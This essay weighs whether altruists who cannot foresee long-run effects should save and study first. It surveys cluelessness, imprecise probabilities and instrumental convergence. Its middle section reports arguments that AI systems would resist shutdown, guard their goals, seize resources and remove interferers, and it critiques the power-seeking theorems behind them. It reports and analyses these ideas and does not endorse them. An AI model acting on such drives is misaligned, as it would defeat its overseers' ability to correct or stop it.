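# Instrumental convergence and low-footprint capacity building when long-run effects are unknown

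## The question and the terms it needs

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources, knowledge and survival. The thesis matters to altruists who want to improve the long-run future but do not know how. Suppose a donor has $10,000 and cares about everyone her gift could ever affect. She has read the arguments for distributing bednets, preventing wars and making artificial intelligence safe, and has found credible reasons to think that each would make the far future better, but also that each would make it worse. She can give the money away now on a hunch, save it, or spend some months studying the question before she decides.

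Saving and studying look attractive because the donor will want money and understanding to act on whatever she eventually concludes about bednets or wars. If money, knowledge and ability serve almost any goal, does a person who is clueless about everything else have good reason to gather them? Or do saving and studying themselves change the world in ways she is just as clueless about?

The donor's final goal, which she wants for its own sake, is welfare. Money is an instrumental goal because she wants it for what it will let her do. Your successors are your future self and later people with your values. Capacity building means increasing what your successors will know, own or be able to do, instead of intervening directly.

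### Simple and complex cluelessness

Nobody can foresee most of what their actions will cause, and philosophers have long worried about what follows from that. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) argued that this worry conflates two different problems.

Suppose you stop on the way home to help an old lady across the road. You both reach every later point of your journeys at a slightly different time, which delays strangers by a few seconds. Some of those strangers will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, with a lifetime of different consequences and different descendants. These effects neither fade with time nor cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk in which each effect adds or subtracts one unit of value with equal probability, so the expected size of the total grows with the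 square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects, the expected distance from zero is about 80 units, far more than a benefit of one unit to the old lady, so your help is roughly as likely to make history go worse as better.

This is simple cluelessness, which Greaves thinks is harmless. People have to choose by expected value (the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up), not by how things actually turn out. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. You should give the two stories equal probability, so they cancel out, and helping has the higher expected value because it benefits the old lady.

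That step relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence for them is symmetric. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If you know only that someone will take a single-coloured book from a shelf, red has a probability of one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but far less when each colour is a separate option. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be true, even though nobody can yet state it, and that it clearly applies to the mirrored stories. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejects the distinction between simple and other cases and considers cluelessness a worse problem than Greaves does.

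Greaves says complex cluelessness arises between two actions when there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one would tend systematically to be much better, some reasons to think the same of the other, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Charity evaluators count the young children whose deaths the nets avert. They leave out the effect on population size, which depends on the survivors, the survivors' own children, and the hard-to-estimate response of birth rates to lower child mortality. They also leave out political effects, such as the possibility that outside funding for clinics might weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. Such effects could easily add up to more than the benefit to the child. The arguments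 that the world has too many people don't mirror the arguments that it has too few, because they rest on different evidence, and an inconclusive debate between them is no reason to treat the two sides as equally likely to be right.

Greaves is less sure of this half of the paper. She points out that choosing a degree, having children and giving up caffeine all fit the three conditions, yet most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. Perhaps the donor's unease has some other source.

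Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns in his *Resource guide* (2025) that writers use "clueless" in several senses. The complex sense is the one that matters for the donor. She is clueless in this sense about two actions when she has no justified view on which has the better total consequences, because the reasons conflict and she cannot weigh them.

### Unawareness and sets of probabilities

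The bednet donor can name the considerations she cannot weigh, but often people cannot do even that. Unawareness means not having conceived of some possible outcomes, or having conceived of them only in coarse outline. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) uses "awareness set" for the hypotheses a person has thought of and "catch-all" for every remaining possibility. Coarseness is a problem even inside the awareness set. For example, "a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims takes over" covers worlds in which humans get nothing and worlds in which the AI leaves them one per cent of the reachable universe. Someone might weight those two versions 0.8 and 0.2, or the reverse, and have no grounds for preferring either.

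Overlooking a relevant factor can leave someone with several candidate probabilities instead of a single wrong one. *Ambiguity and awareness* (Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin 2020) gives the example of a policy-maker who has to judge whether a cheap hygiene campaign will contain an epidemic. She knows that public compliance matters, but it has not occurred to her that household size does too. Trials in other countries have given conflicting results, and she cannot tell which of those countries hers resembles because she does not know what the relevant difference is. She is left with two candidate probabilities of success, 7/11 (about 64 per cent), which is correct if households are small, and 9/26 (about 35 per cent), which is correct if they are large. Someone who knew how both factors work would put the probability at 23/48, a little under one half, and the policy-maker's two figures merge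 into this one once she thinks of household size.

The example is this neat because the modellers know which factor is missing. Nobody can give the donor the corresponding table for the next thousand years. So the model gives her a reason to hold more than one figure, but it does not determine how far apart the figures should be, which matters a good deal.

Imprecise probabilities represent beliefs of this kind with a set of probability functions, called the person's representor, where standard theory uses a single function. Defenders of imprecision take a wide set to mean that the evidence favours no member over the others, so choosing one would be arbitrary. They do not mean that the set contains a right number that more thought would find.

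### Comparing options

With a single probability function, the option with the higher expected value is better. Comparing options under many functions requires a further rule. DiGiovanni adopts a version of the maximality rule, under which option A is better than option B if and only if A has the higher expected value under every function in the representor. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good under every function.

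Suppose the donor's representor contains only two probability functions, one hopeful and one gloomy, which differ on how the conflicting arguments about project A balance out.

| Option | Expected value, hopeful function | Expected value, gloomy function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | −1 |
| A plus a sure bonus of 0.1 | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

A is better than doing nothing under the hopeful function and worse under the gloomy one, so the two are incomparable. Adding the bonus improves A under both functions, but A with the bonus is still incomparable with doing nothing. Philosophers call this feature of incomparable options insensitivity to mild sweetening. If A and doing nothing were exactly equal in value, any bonus, however small, would make A better. Being unable to tell which option is better is therefore different from judging them equally good.

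In the example, a bonus is "mild" if it is no more than 1, because A beats doing nothing under the gloomy function only when the bonus exceeds 1. With a bonus of 1.5, the values of A become 3.5 and 0.5, so A is better than doing nothing under both functions, even though the donor's estimate of A is as imprecise as before. Imprecision alone therefore does not make options incomparable. A case for saving money has to compare how much the donor's successors gain from having it with how widely her probability functions disagree about everything else that saving does.

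Incomparability also leaves open what she may do. Greaves considers three rules.

- On the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every function. The donor may choose A or do nothing, as she likes.
- On the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value under any function. A fails, and so does doing nothing, which leaves her in a dilemma.
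- On the supervaluational rule, there is no fact of the matter about whether she may choose A, because the functions disagree about it.

Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule is the most promising explanation of why such choices feel uncomfortable. The liberal rule explains the discomfort less well because it puts the donor in the position of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good options, and most people in that position would simply pick one.

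### Low and high footprints

DiGiovanni distinguishes high-footprint capacity building, which works by changing the wider world, from low-footprint capacity building, which aims to change little besides the builder's own means. His high-footprint examples are building a community or movement, promoting values broadly, trying to make civilisation wiser, and gaining significant influence over how people develop, deploy or govern artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do). His low-footprint examples are saving money, forming connections with a few influential people whose priorities are very similar to one's own, and doing research but sharing it selectively.

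The restriction to low-footprint capacity building is essential because the same work can affect other people a lot or very little. A paper on which causes deserve money will move other people's money if it is widely read, but informs only its author if it is never shared. Footprint is also a matter of degree. A donor who puts her $10,000 into an index fund has a small footprint. If she persuades fifty friends to do the same, her footprint is somewhat larger, even though all of them are only saving.

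Low-footprint capacity building is appealing because, if you could add to your future money and knowledge while holding everything else fixed, you would only be giving your successors more options. Effects on things other than the intended target are called off-target effects. Everyone agrees that real saving and study have some, but people disagree about whether they are small enough, or balanced enough, that the case for gathering means still holds.

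### How the debate arose

Much of the advice to save, study and act later came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available. DiGiovanni challenged this advice in 2025 in a series of essays on the movement's EA Forum, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. He argued that unawareness leaves impartial altruists with no justification for ranking any action, including inaction, above any other, and he applied this conclusion to both kinds of capacity building.

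A year later, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) judged in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* that the argument had drawn little public response and no definitive critique. They invited essays that attacked one of DiGiovanni's premises, attacked the inference from those premises, or accepted the conclusion and proposed what an altruist should do anyway. Macroscopic Ventures funded the essay prizes and a separate prize of up to $50,000 for an entry good enough to change the debate. On 29 August, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* that they had received 76 entries. Elliott Thornley won first place and $2,500. Magnus Vinding and an author writing as "Impartial Partially" shared second place, with $1,500 each. The judges withheld the large prize and said that the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

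The panel was not neutral, and the organisers did not claim it was. DiGiovanni was one of its three members. Jesse Clifton was first author of a background essay for the sequence, and the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen had written a paper called *Maximal Cluelessness*. Their verdict is good evidence that the essays did not persuade well-informed opponents, but weaker evidence that the essays were wrong.

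Advocates of building capacity first hold that better-informed, wealthier successors will choose better than anyone can today, so the clueless donor should equip them. DiGiovanni holds that even quiet saving and private study have large-scale side effects that nobody can weigh, so they are no better supported than the alternatives. Michael Dickens, in an entry from the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), maintains that altruists should act on their best guess, as if their probabilities were precise. Vinding would replace the all-or-nothing maximality rule with a graded comparison, on which one option can have more support than another without agreement across the whole representor. He thinks research and flexible resources do well by that measure. Thornley keeps the imprecise probabilities and argues that a donor can still sometimes rule out an action that is best under none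 of them. Impartial Partially defends a form of bracketing, the policy of choosing by the effects one can weigh and setting aside the rest. This policy may well favour helping people now over saving for later.

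## Why the same means serve many goals

The donor's case for saving and studying begins with the claim that money and knowledge serve almost any goal. Philosophers made that claim long before anyone connected it with cluelessness, and used it mainly to work out what people or machines with unknown goals would want. The donor, by contrast, knows her goal but is unsure of nearly everything else.

### From primary goods to artificial agents

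In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own wealth, talents or aims in life. He argued that they would still want primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, because a rational person wants these whatever else she wants. For example, a future priest and a future racing driver can both use freedom of movement and some money.

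In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin finds the same idea in Kant. Whatever their goals, people with limited strength and knowledge will sometimes need help, so each has a reason to want others to be disposed to give it. Kant and Rawls both used the idea to reach welcome conclusions about beneficence and justice.

Rawls let the people behind the veil of ignorance keep their general knowledge of economics, politics and psychology, so they know what money can buy even though they do not know what they want. The donor, by contrast, knows that she wants welfare but does not know how her money will affect it over the next thousand years.

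Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, applied the idea to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example was a robot built to play chess, which would resist being switched off because it could then no longer play. He expected almost any goal-seeking system to protect itself, preserve its goals, improve itself and acquire resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the instrumental convergence thesis under that name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defended it alongside the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If orthogonality is true, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence that it will want anything humane. Bostrom thought one could still predict its intermediate aims. He identified five that, if attained, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of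 situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists can go on working for its goal.
- **Goal preservation.** An agent whose goal changes will stop working for the old one. A machine that wants paperclips has reason to stop anyone from making it want staples.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning leads to better decisions, whatever the decisions are about.
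- **Better technology.** Good tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent wants.
- **Resources.** Nearly every project uses energy and matter, and an agent can trade what it does not need.

Bostrom drew a much darker conclusion from his list than Rawls drew from primary goods. He argued that a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove anyone who might interfere. The donor's plans are a modest version of the same list. Saving is resource acquisition, study is cognitive enhancement, and her hope that her successors will keep her goal is a form of goal preservation.

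### Power as a range of options

Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals" could mean nearly all goals or just many, and he gave no way to count them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) supplies one. It models an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states and a rule for how each action moves the agent between them. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning each state a number. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The agent knows where each action leads, or the probability of each result, and follows the plan that collects the most reward.

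An agent at a fork can go left to end state A, or right to a junction where it can choose B, C or D. It stays forever in the end state it reaches. An observer who doesn't know what the agent wants could assign each end state an independent random value between 0 and 1. Each of the four is equally likely to get the highest value, and three of them are on the right, so going right is best three times in four.

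Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the value an agent can secure from there on if it acts optimally, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best plan collects from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward in the current state, because the agent can't control where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, since a total over an endless future would grow without limit as γ approached 1. At the fork, end state A has power 1/2, the average of one random draw, and the junction has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

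The action that gives an agent more power can still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which going north gives access to three end states and going north-east gives quicker access to two of them. North has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but north-east is the better move two times in three, because going north only delays the agent unless the third end state is the best one. The donor likewise loses time if she saves her money to keep a third project open and the best project turns out to be one of two that she could have funded today.

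### What "most goals" means

The figure of three in four came from drawing all the values independently from the same distribution. An observer who was sure that the agent valued A most would be certain that it would go left. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on the observer's opinions, so they counted rearrangements of the values.

Any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the end states A, B, C and D in 24 ways. A gets the 10 in six of them, and in the other eighteen the best end state is on the right. The set of all rearrangements of one reward function is called its orbit. Turner and colleagues say a claim holds for "most" goals if, in every orbit, at least as many members support the claim as contradict it.

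Turner and colleagues' proof pairs arrangements that favour left with arrangements that favour right. When left is best, A has the 10, so exchanging the values of A and B gives B the 10 and makes right best. Each of the six arrangements that favour left has its own partner among those that favour right, and twelve more that favour right remain. The same pairing is possible in much larger environments if one path's options contain a copy of the other's, meaning that someone could turn the smaller set into part of the larger one just by relabelling states. At least as many arrangements then favour the path with the larger set as favour the other path.

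Turner and colleagues apply the result to survival. In many environments the "off" state is a single end state that the agent can never leave, while staying on gives access to many others. In the video game Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of final configurations reachable. So most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the real scoring rules. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

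"Most" here means most members of an orbit, with each member counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members are more likely than others in practice, because designers try to give their systems good goals. Much of the criticism of the thesis is about how much this difference in likelihood matters.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow splits Bostrom's thesis into a claim about what would be useful to have and a claim about what it is rational to pursue. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is not trying to become a billionaire, because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money. The usefulness claim is nearly empty if it ignores what an agent must give up to get something, since free birthday candles are also useful in that sense and no one predicts that machines will stockpile them.

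Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents have several goals at once. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He separates the claim that agents will pursue some power from the far stronger claim that they will pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for expecting an AI catastrophe needs the stronger claim, but the donor, who wants to keep $10,000 and read some papers, does not. She still has to account for what she gives up by doing so, including the good that the money would have done this year.

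Sharadin approaches the same gap through the word "promote". On the account he favours, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. For example, cooking and eating people would serve almost any goal a man called Brett might have better than cooking and eating poison, but this is a reason to fear Brett only if he is likely to face that choice. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources serves almost any goal better than acquiring none, but not better than acquiring a moderate amount. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum does equally well with one dollar or a million.

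The gum example is weaker against altruists than against Bostrom, because a person who wants as much welfare as possible can nearly always use more money, even beyond a moderate sum. But Sharadin's demand for a comparison applies just as much to her. Saving $10,000 serves almost any goal better than burning it, but she has to compare saving it with giving it to the best charity she knows. The general usefulness of money does not settle that comparison, because the charity can use money too.

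### Random desires without a bias towards resources

Gallow also tests the thesis with decision theory. He supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random, so that every outcome has the same expected value, each value is as likely to fall above that average as below it, and each value is independent of the others. Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off choice.

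This is consistent with the fork. The agent at the fork has four complete plans, three of which start by going right. Between the plans that end in A and B, it is equally likely to prefer either, as Gallow says. The bias towards the right appears only because the agent can postpone part of its choice. Gallow gives a similar case in which an agent can take today's prize and end the game or wait for tomorrow's, and he agrees that random desires will usually favour waiting. He therefore accepts a bias towards acts that allow more choices later.

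He denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either stop now and be permanently safe, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death, and that it faces the same choice each time it survives. Only one of its possible plans involves stopping immediately, while many involve playing at least one round, so an agent that settles on a plan at the outset and sticks to it will probably play.

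That verdict depends on counting "safe after one round" and "safe after two rounds" as separate outcomes with unrelated values. An agent that cared only about whether it ended up alive or dead would stop at once if it preferred life and keep playing if it preferred death, and a random agent would be equally likely to have either preference. The roulette case does show that keeping choices open differs from staying alive, but it is poor evidence about what an agent with ordinary preferences would do.

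Gallow also finds that random desires favour acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average of the randomly drawn values of its possible outcomes, so a gamble is rarely the best option, while a sure outcome can easily be very good or very bad. In Gallow's example with three acts, the agent chooses the most predictable act about 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable about 29 per cent. He thinks this bias may count slightly against cognitive enhancement, since an agent cannot foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer.

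The other bias is towards keeping one's present desires. In Gallow's example, an agent that keeps its desires can later choose between two prizes, while an agent that changes them will end up with one particular prize. Keeping them leaves two of the three outcomes reachable, so if the values come from the same distribution, keeping is best two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Their argument concerns only rationality. The donor would still lose something if her successors stopped caring about welfare, even if nobody had reasoned badly.

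### Counting states and counting values

Thorstad argued in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that the leading power-seeking theorems face five challenges. His 2026 article develops an objection he calls the Dreamland Problem. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with a huge network of states, such as counting one sheep or another, which an agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by the reasoning of Turner and colleagues, most goals would favour going in and counting sheep for ever. If that is right, engineers can easily make a dangerous system harmless. But if a sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much alike and treat the network as it treats "off", then the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

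At the fork, if B, C and D always have the same value, going right is best only half the time, the same as going left. Extra options raise the chance of finding something better only to the extent that their values differ. Three investment funds that hold the same shares, for example, count as one option. The Dreamland Problem is therefore a good objection to counting options by their labels, but it does not refute the argument for options whose values vary.

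Thorstad's other objection is that we learn little about actual agents by rearranging their values. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and gives the two outcomes values of 1 and −100. Swapping the values makes robbery worth 1 and helping worth −100. Thorstad does not think he could easily have turned out like that. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might have done creates more rearrangements that favour crime, but does not make this any likelier. An AI system that learns its values from reasonable training data is also unlikely to end up with a random rearrangement of them.

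This seems right as an objection to using the theorems to predict what AI systems will do, because such predictions need evidence about how training shapes goals and the theorems provide none. Counting rearrangements is still a fair way to represent ignorance when an observer has no reason to expect one arrangement over another. The donor will need to ask whether she has any such reason.

Observations of trained systems could supply some of the missing evidence. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. Thorstad admits that GPT-4o is far from the best model. One answer in a conversation is also weak evidence of what a system will do on a long task where it has real tools and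 could gain from extra resources.

### How much of the thesis survives

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis than Gallow, Sharadin or Thorstad. He drops the reward functions and represents a situation by the set of lotteries available in it. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes that the agent could bring about by some strategy. A "random agent" maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no set of values and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything.

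Tarsney then compares four ways in which situation X might give an agent more power than situation Y.

| X gives more power than Y because | A random agent's choice between them |
| --- | --- |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | More likely to choose X |
| X extends the lotteries Y offers in every direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| X offers a relabelled copy of every lottery Y offers, and others besides | At least as likely to choose X |
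| X extends a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries in every direction | More likely to choose X |

Survival usually falls under the top row, because a living agent can typically get the results of its own death by doing nothing, and can do other things as well. Free information does too. An agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway, so learning removes none of the lotteries available to it. Money comes closest to the second row if it makes the agent more effective at everything, though Tarsney grants that this is quite an idealisation. The agent will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a situation that extends its current one in every direction.

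Tarsney and Gallow thus treat knowledge differently. Gallow stresses that a cleverer agent's choices are hard to predict. Tarsney assumes that the agent will use what it learns for the same goal. Its choices then change only where the new information makes another choice better, so their unpredictability is no loss to the agent. Tarsney's treatment is better for anyone with a single probability function and a stable goal, provided that the information is free.

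Real choices rarely fit the table, since most close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can eliminate one outcome of its choice, leaving each of the other three with probability 1/3. In another, it can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving each of the other three with probability 1/6.

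| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Whether eliminating an outcome or boosting one gives "more power" depends on which agent is more likely, so an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals cannot rank the two options. Altruists face the same difficulty when they compare kinds of capacity. A reserve fund against disasters suits someone who thinks most futures are good and a few are terrible, while research into one rare opportunity suits someone who thinks most futures are worth little.

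Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis is strongest for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such power is close to the best thing any agent could have. The thesis may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a crowded world, such as the one a donor with $10,000 lives in, where power is risky and rules out some pleasant lives.

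Together, these arguments support the claim that, other things equal, having more distinct options is good for an agent that can choose among them. Those other things include the effort and resources needed to get the options, the alternative given up and the number of values that really differ, and the theorems don't specify any of these.

### A known goal in an unknown world

All these results vary the goal while holding the workings of the world fixed and known, so they concern robustness across goals. The donor needs robustness across models of the world, meaning that money and knowledge help one fixed goal, welfare, under every model she takes seriously. A full tank of petrol that can take a driver to any of a hundred towns is useful even before she has chosen one. It is much less useful if she wants to reach one particular town and has no map, and driving may take her further away.

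Turner and colleagues consider a version of the driver's problem in an appendix. Their agent starts in an environment with five end states, but two of these can each be reached only by a single action hidden among an astronomical number of others. With values between 0 and 1 as before, an agent that knows everything gets the best of the five, worth 5/6 on average. An agent that has not discovered the hidden actions gets the best of three, worth 3/4. An agent that does not know where any action leads acts at random and gets the average of a single draw, 1/2. Similarly, an agent at the fork that cannot tell the doors to B, C and D apart gains nothing from the extra options, because going right gives it 1/2 on average, the same as going left.

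The donor's case sometimes has the same structure as the fork. Let A be funding bednets now, and let B, C and D be three projects that her successors could fund if she saves. Her goal never changes, but the amount of welfare each project produces depends on which model of the world is true. She does not know which one is, so she does not know the four amounts, just as the observer does not know what the agent at the fork wants. Drawing a model at random therefore gives the four projects random values, as drawing a goal at random does for the options at the fork. Saving leads to the best project three times in four, and its average value is 3/4, compared with 1/2 for funding bednets now.

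The translation assumes that the donor's successors will learn enough about the true model to pick the best of B, C and D. It also assumes symmetric ignorance, meaning that swapping the amounts of welfare assigned to any two projects would not change her probabilities. Only simple cluelessness has this symmetry, so the donor would be applying the permutation argument to complex cluelessness, where Greaves denied that indifference applies.

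The donor would not need symmetry if saving kept every option open on the same terms, including A. Saving would then fall under the top row of Tarsney's first table. It would be at least as good as funding bednets under every probability function in her representor, as long as her successors would choose the best option under that function. This is the most secure argument from convergence to advice for altruists, and it explains why saving appeals to people who agree on little else. It does not quite apply to the donor, because bednets bought in ten years will not protect a child who catches malaria this summer.

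Both routes also require that the side effects of saving, such as its influence on markets or on what other donors do, not outweigh the gain from choosing later. In the rewritten case, saving is ahead by 1/4 before side effects are counted. If their expected value is zero under every function in her representor, the lead stays at 1/4. If it ranges from −0.2 to +0.2 across the functions, saving leads by between 0.05 and 0.45, so it is still better under all of them. If it ranges from −0.5 to +0.5, saving is between 0.25 behind and 0.75 ahead, and the maximality rule makes the two options incomparable.

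A commenter on the EA Forum, in *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, sees a tension between instrumental convergence and the view that altruists cannot justify even basic learning, and asks whether an impartial paperclip maximiser would have to be clueless too. It probably would, if it cared about every paperclip there will ever be and knew as little about the distant future as the donor does. Bostrom predicts that such a machine will gather energy and build factories, but this assumes it can tell that doing so will, on balance, lead to more paperclips. Convergence and cluelessness are therefore consistent. The commenter's better point is that agents find out how things work by learning, and that learning seems to work in much the same way in every other field.

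The theorems also measure how useful power is to the agent that holds it, whereas the donor cares about everyone. Tarsney points out that power need not be scarce. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would defer to anyone who asked for different toppings, each has complete power over the order. When people want different things and won't defer, one person's power to get an outcome depends on others lacking the power to prevent it, so resources are at least partly rivalrous. If money and knowledge serve almost any goal, they also serve bad ones. A thief can spend the donor's savings, a rival can use her research, and successors who no longer share her aims will find both as useful as she did.

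## The case for gathering knowledge and resources first

Altruists who recommend gathering knowledge and resources before using them often begin by noting how many times they have had to change their minds. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) compares them to a hiker who is fine-tuning his route and how much water to carry when he notices that the magnet in his compass has come loose, which makes everything he worked out from the compass worthless. Bostrom calls such a discovery a crucial consideration, one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some large subgoal.

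Crucial considerations can follow one another and point in opposite directions, a sequence Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. One of his examples is whether to fund nanotechnology. It could bring better medicine and clean energy, but it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction. If somebody will build it anyway, responsible people should build it first. But they are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers. But nobody will prepare seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer, leaving more time to prepare, so perhaps it should start at once. Bostrom adds several more steps and sees no reason to think the last one is final.

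He thinks people who want to improve welfare everywhere and forever are especially prone to this. Billions of people have tried to have a healthy family and a decent career and have had plenty of feedback, but nobody has had feedback on how to improve the next billion years.

Bostrom had no crisp answer, but he offered some partial remedies. Altruists should avoid hasty action, especially irreversible action, and fund more analysis to find missing considerations. When a new argument seems to transform the value of a policy, they should revise their estimate by less than the argument seems to warrant, because other such arguments will probably turn up. They should allow for doubt about morality itself, for instance by imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Someone whose altruistic reasoning keeps reversing might give more weight to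 near-term aims, or even to her own interests, until her reasoning stabilises. And people should build up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, focusing more on its propensity to use its powers well than on the powers themselves.

The donor with $10,000 can follow the first two pieces of advice with a low footprint, by saving and studying. Improving a civilisation's deliberation is high-footprint work, and the advice about near-term aims leads away from capacity building. So Bostrom's list only partly supports low-footprint capacity building. The fuller case combines three arguments that are easy to confuse: successors will know more, flexible means keep options open, and the usefulness of such means doesn't depend on a particular prediction about the future.

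### Successors will know more

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, calls the strategy "punting to the future" in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013). If Socrates had wanted to know whether the Higgs boson exists, he could not have made progress on the question directly, but he could have helped eventually by encouraging people to think harder about intellectual questions in general. Tomasik believes altruists are in a similar position today, because future discoveries about physics, minds, infinity and values may transform their views of what to do.

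Tomasik also imagines an effective altruist in 1800 who knows almost nothing of modern economics, biology or game theory. If this man bets on the one concrete issue that will matter most centuries later, he will almost certainly choose wrongly. He might still guess correctly that peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone are worth promoting. The example is persuasive about those things, but all of them involve changing the wider world. Tomasik does not argue that saving money or keeping private notes in 1800 would have done as well.

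Tomasik sketches a method for estimating the effect of considerations that nobody has found yet, using the example of a boy called Andrew who is deciding whether to give blood. Andrew dislikes the needles (−1), but then learns that donated blood saves lives (+3). He later comes to believe that humans are ruining nature (−5), notices that farming and driving also kill wild animals (−2), decides that wild animals suffer so much that it is better to have fewer of them (+10), and finally accounts for the time he would spend (−1). His running total goes from −1 to 2, −3, −5, 5 and 4, so his verdict reverses three times.

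If the five discoveries are a random sample, Andrew can estimate the average score of those still to come. His estimate is 1, with a standard error of 2.6, which is too imprecise to show whether future discoveries will tend to favour giving blood. After a hundred discoveries with the same spread, the standard error would fall to about 0.6. Magnus Vinding replied to Tomasik with the objection that an altruist's whole worldview is open to revision and that discoveries depend on one another in ways that are very hard to model. Tomasik concedes that later discoveries might also be larger than earlier ones, if each overturns several of its predecessors. Andrew's estimates would then become less stable as he learned more.

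The computer scientist Paul Christiano makes a more practical argument in *The best reason to give later* (2013). He points out that researchers have rigorously assessed only a very small fraction of existing charities, let alone of everything a charity could do. In the areas they understand, the best interventions are far better than the worst, and the gap is often hard to notice without detailed analysis. He expects similar gaps elsewhere. In an interview with Pablo Stafforini, *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, he said he would not be surprised if his best-guess charity in ten years did several times as much good as his best guess now. Stafforini replied that every effective altruist he could think of with a long enough record of donations had once supported causes they now thought significantly worse than their current ones.

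That record shows that opinions change, but it is weaker evidence that they improve, because the donors judged their old choices by their new opinions. Christiano expects quick progress in comparing broad areas of charity, but says answers about the long-term effects of short-term changes are "much harder to come by". He suspects that few people have tried to find them, since he has seen little public discussion of failed attempts. Because the donor is clueless about long-term effects, her case depends more on this suspicion than on the track record of charity evaluators.

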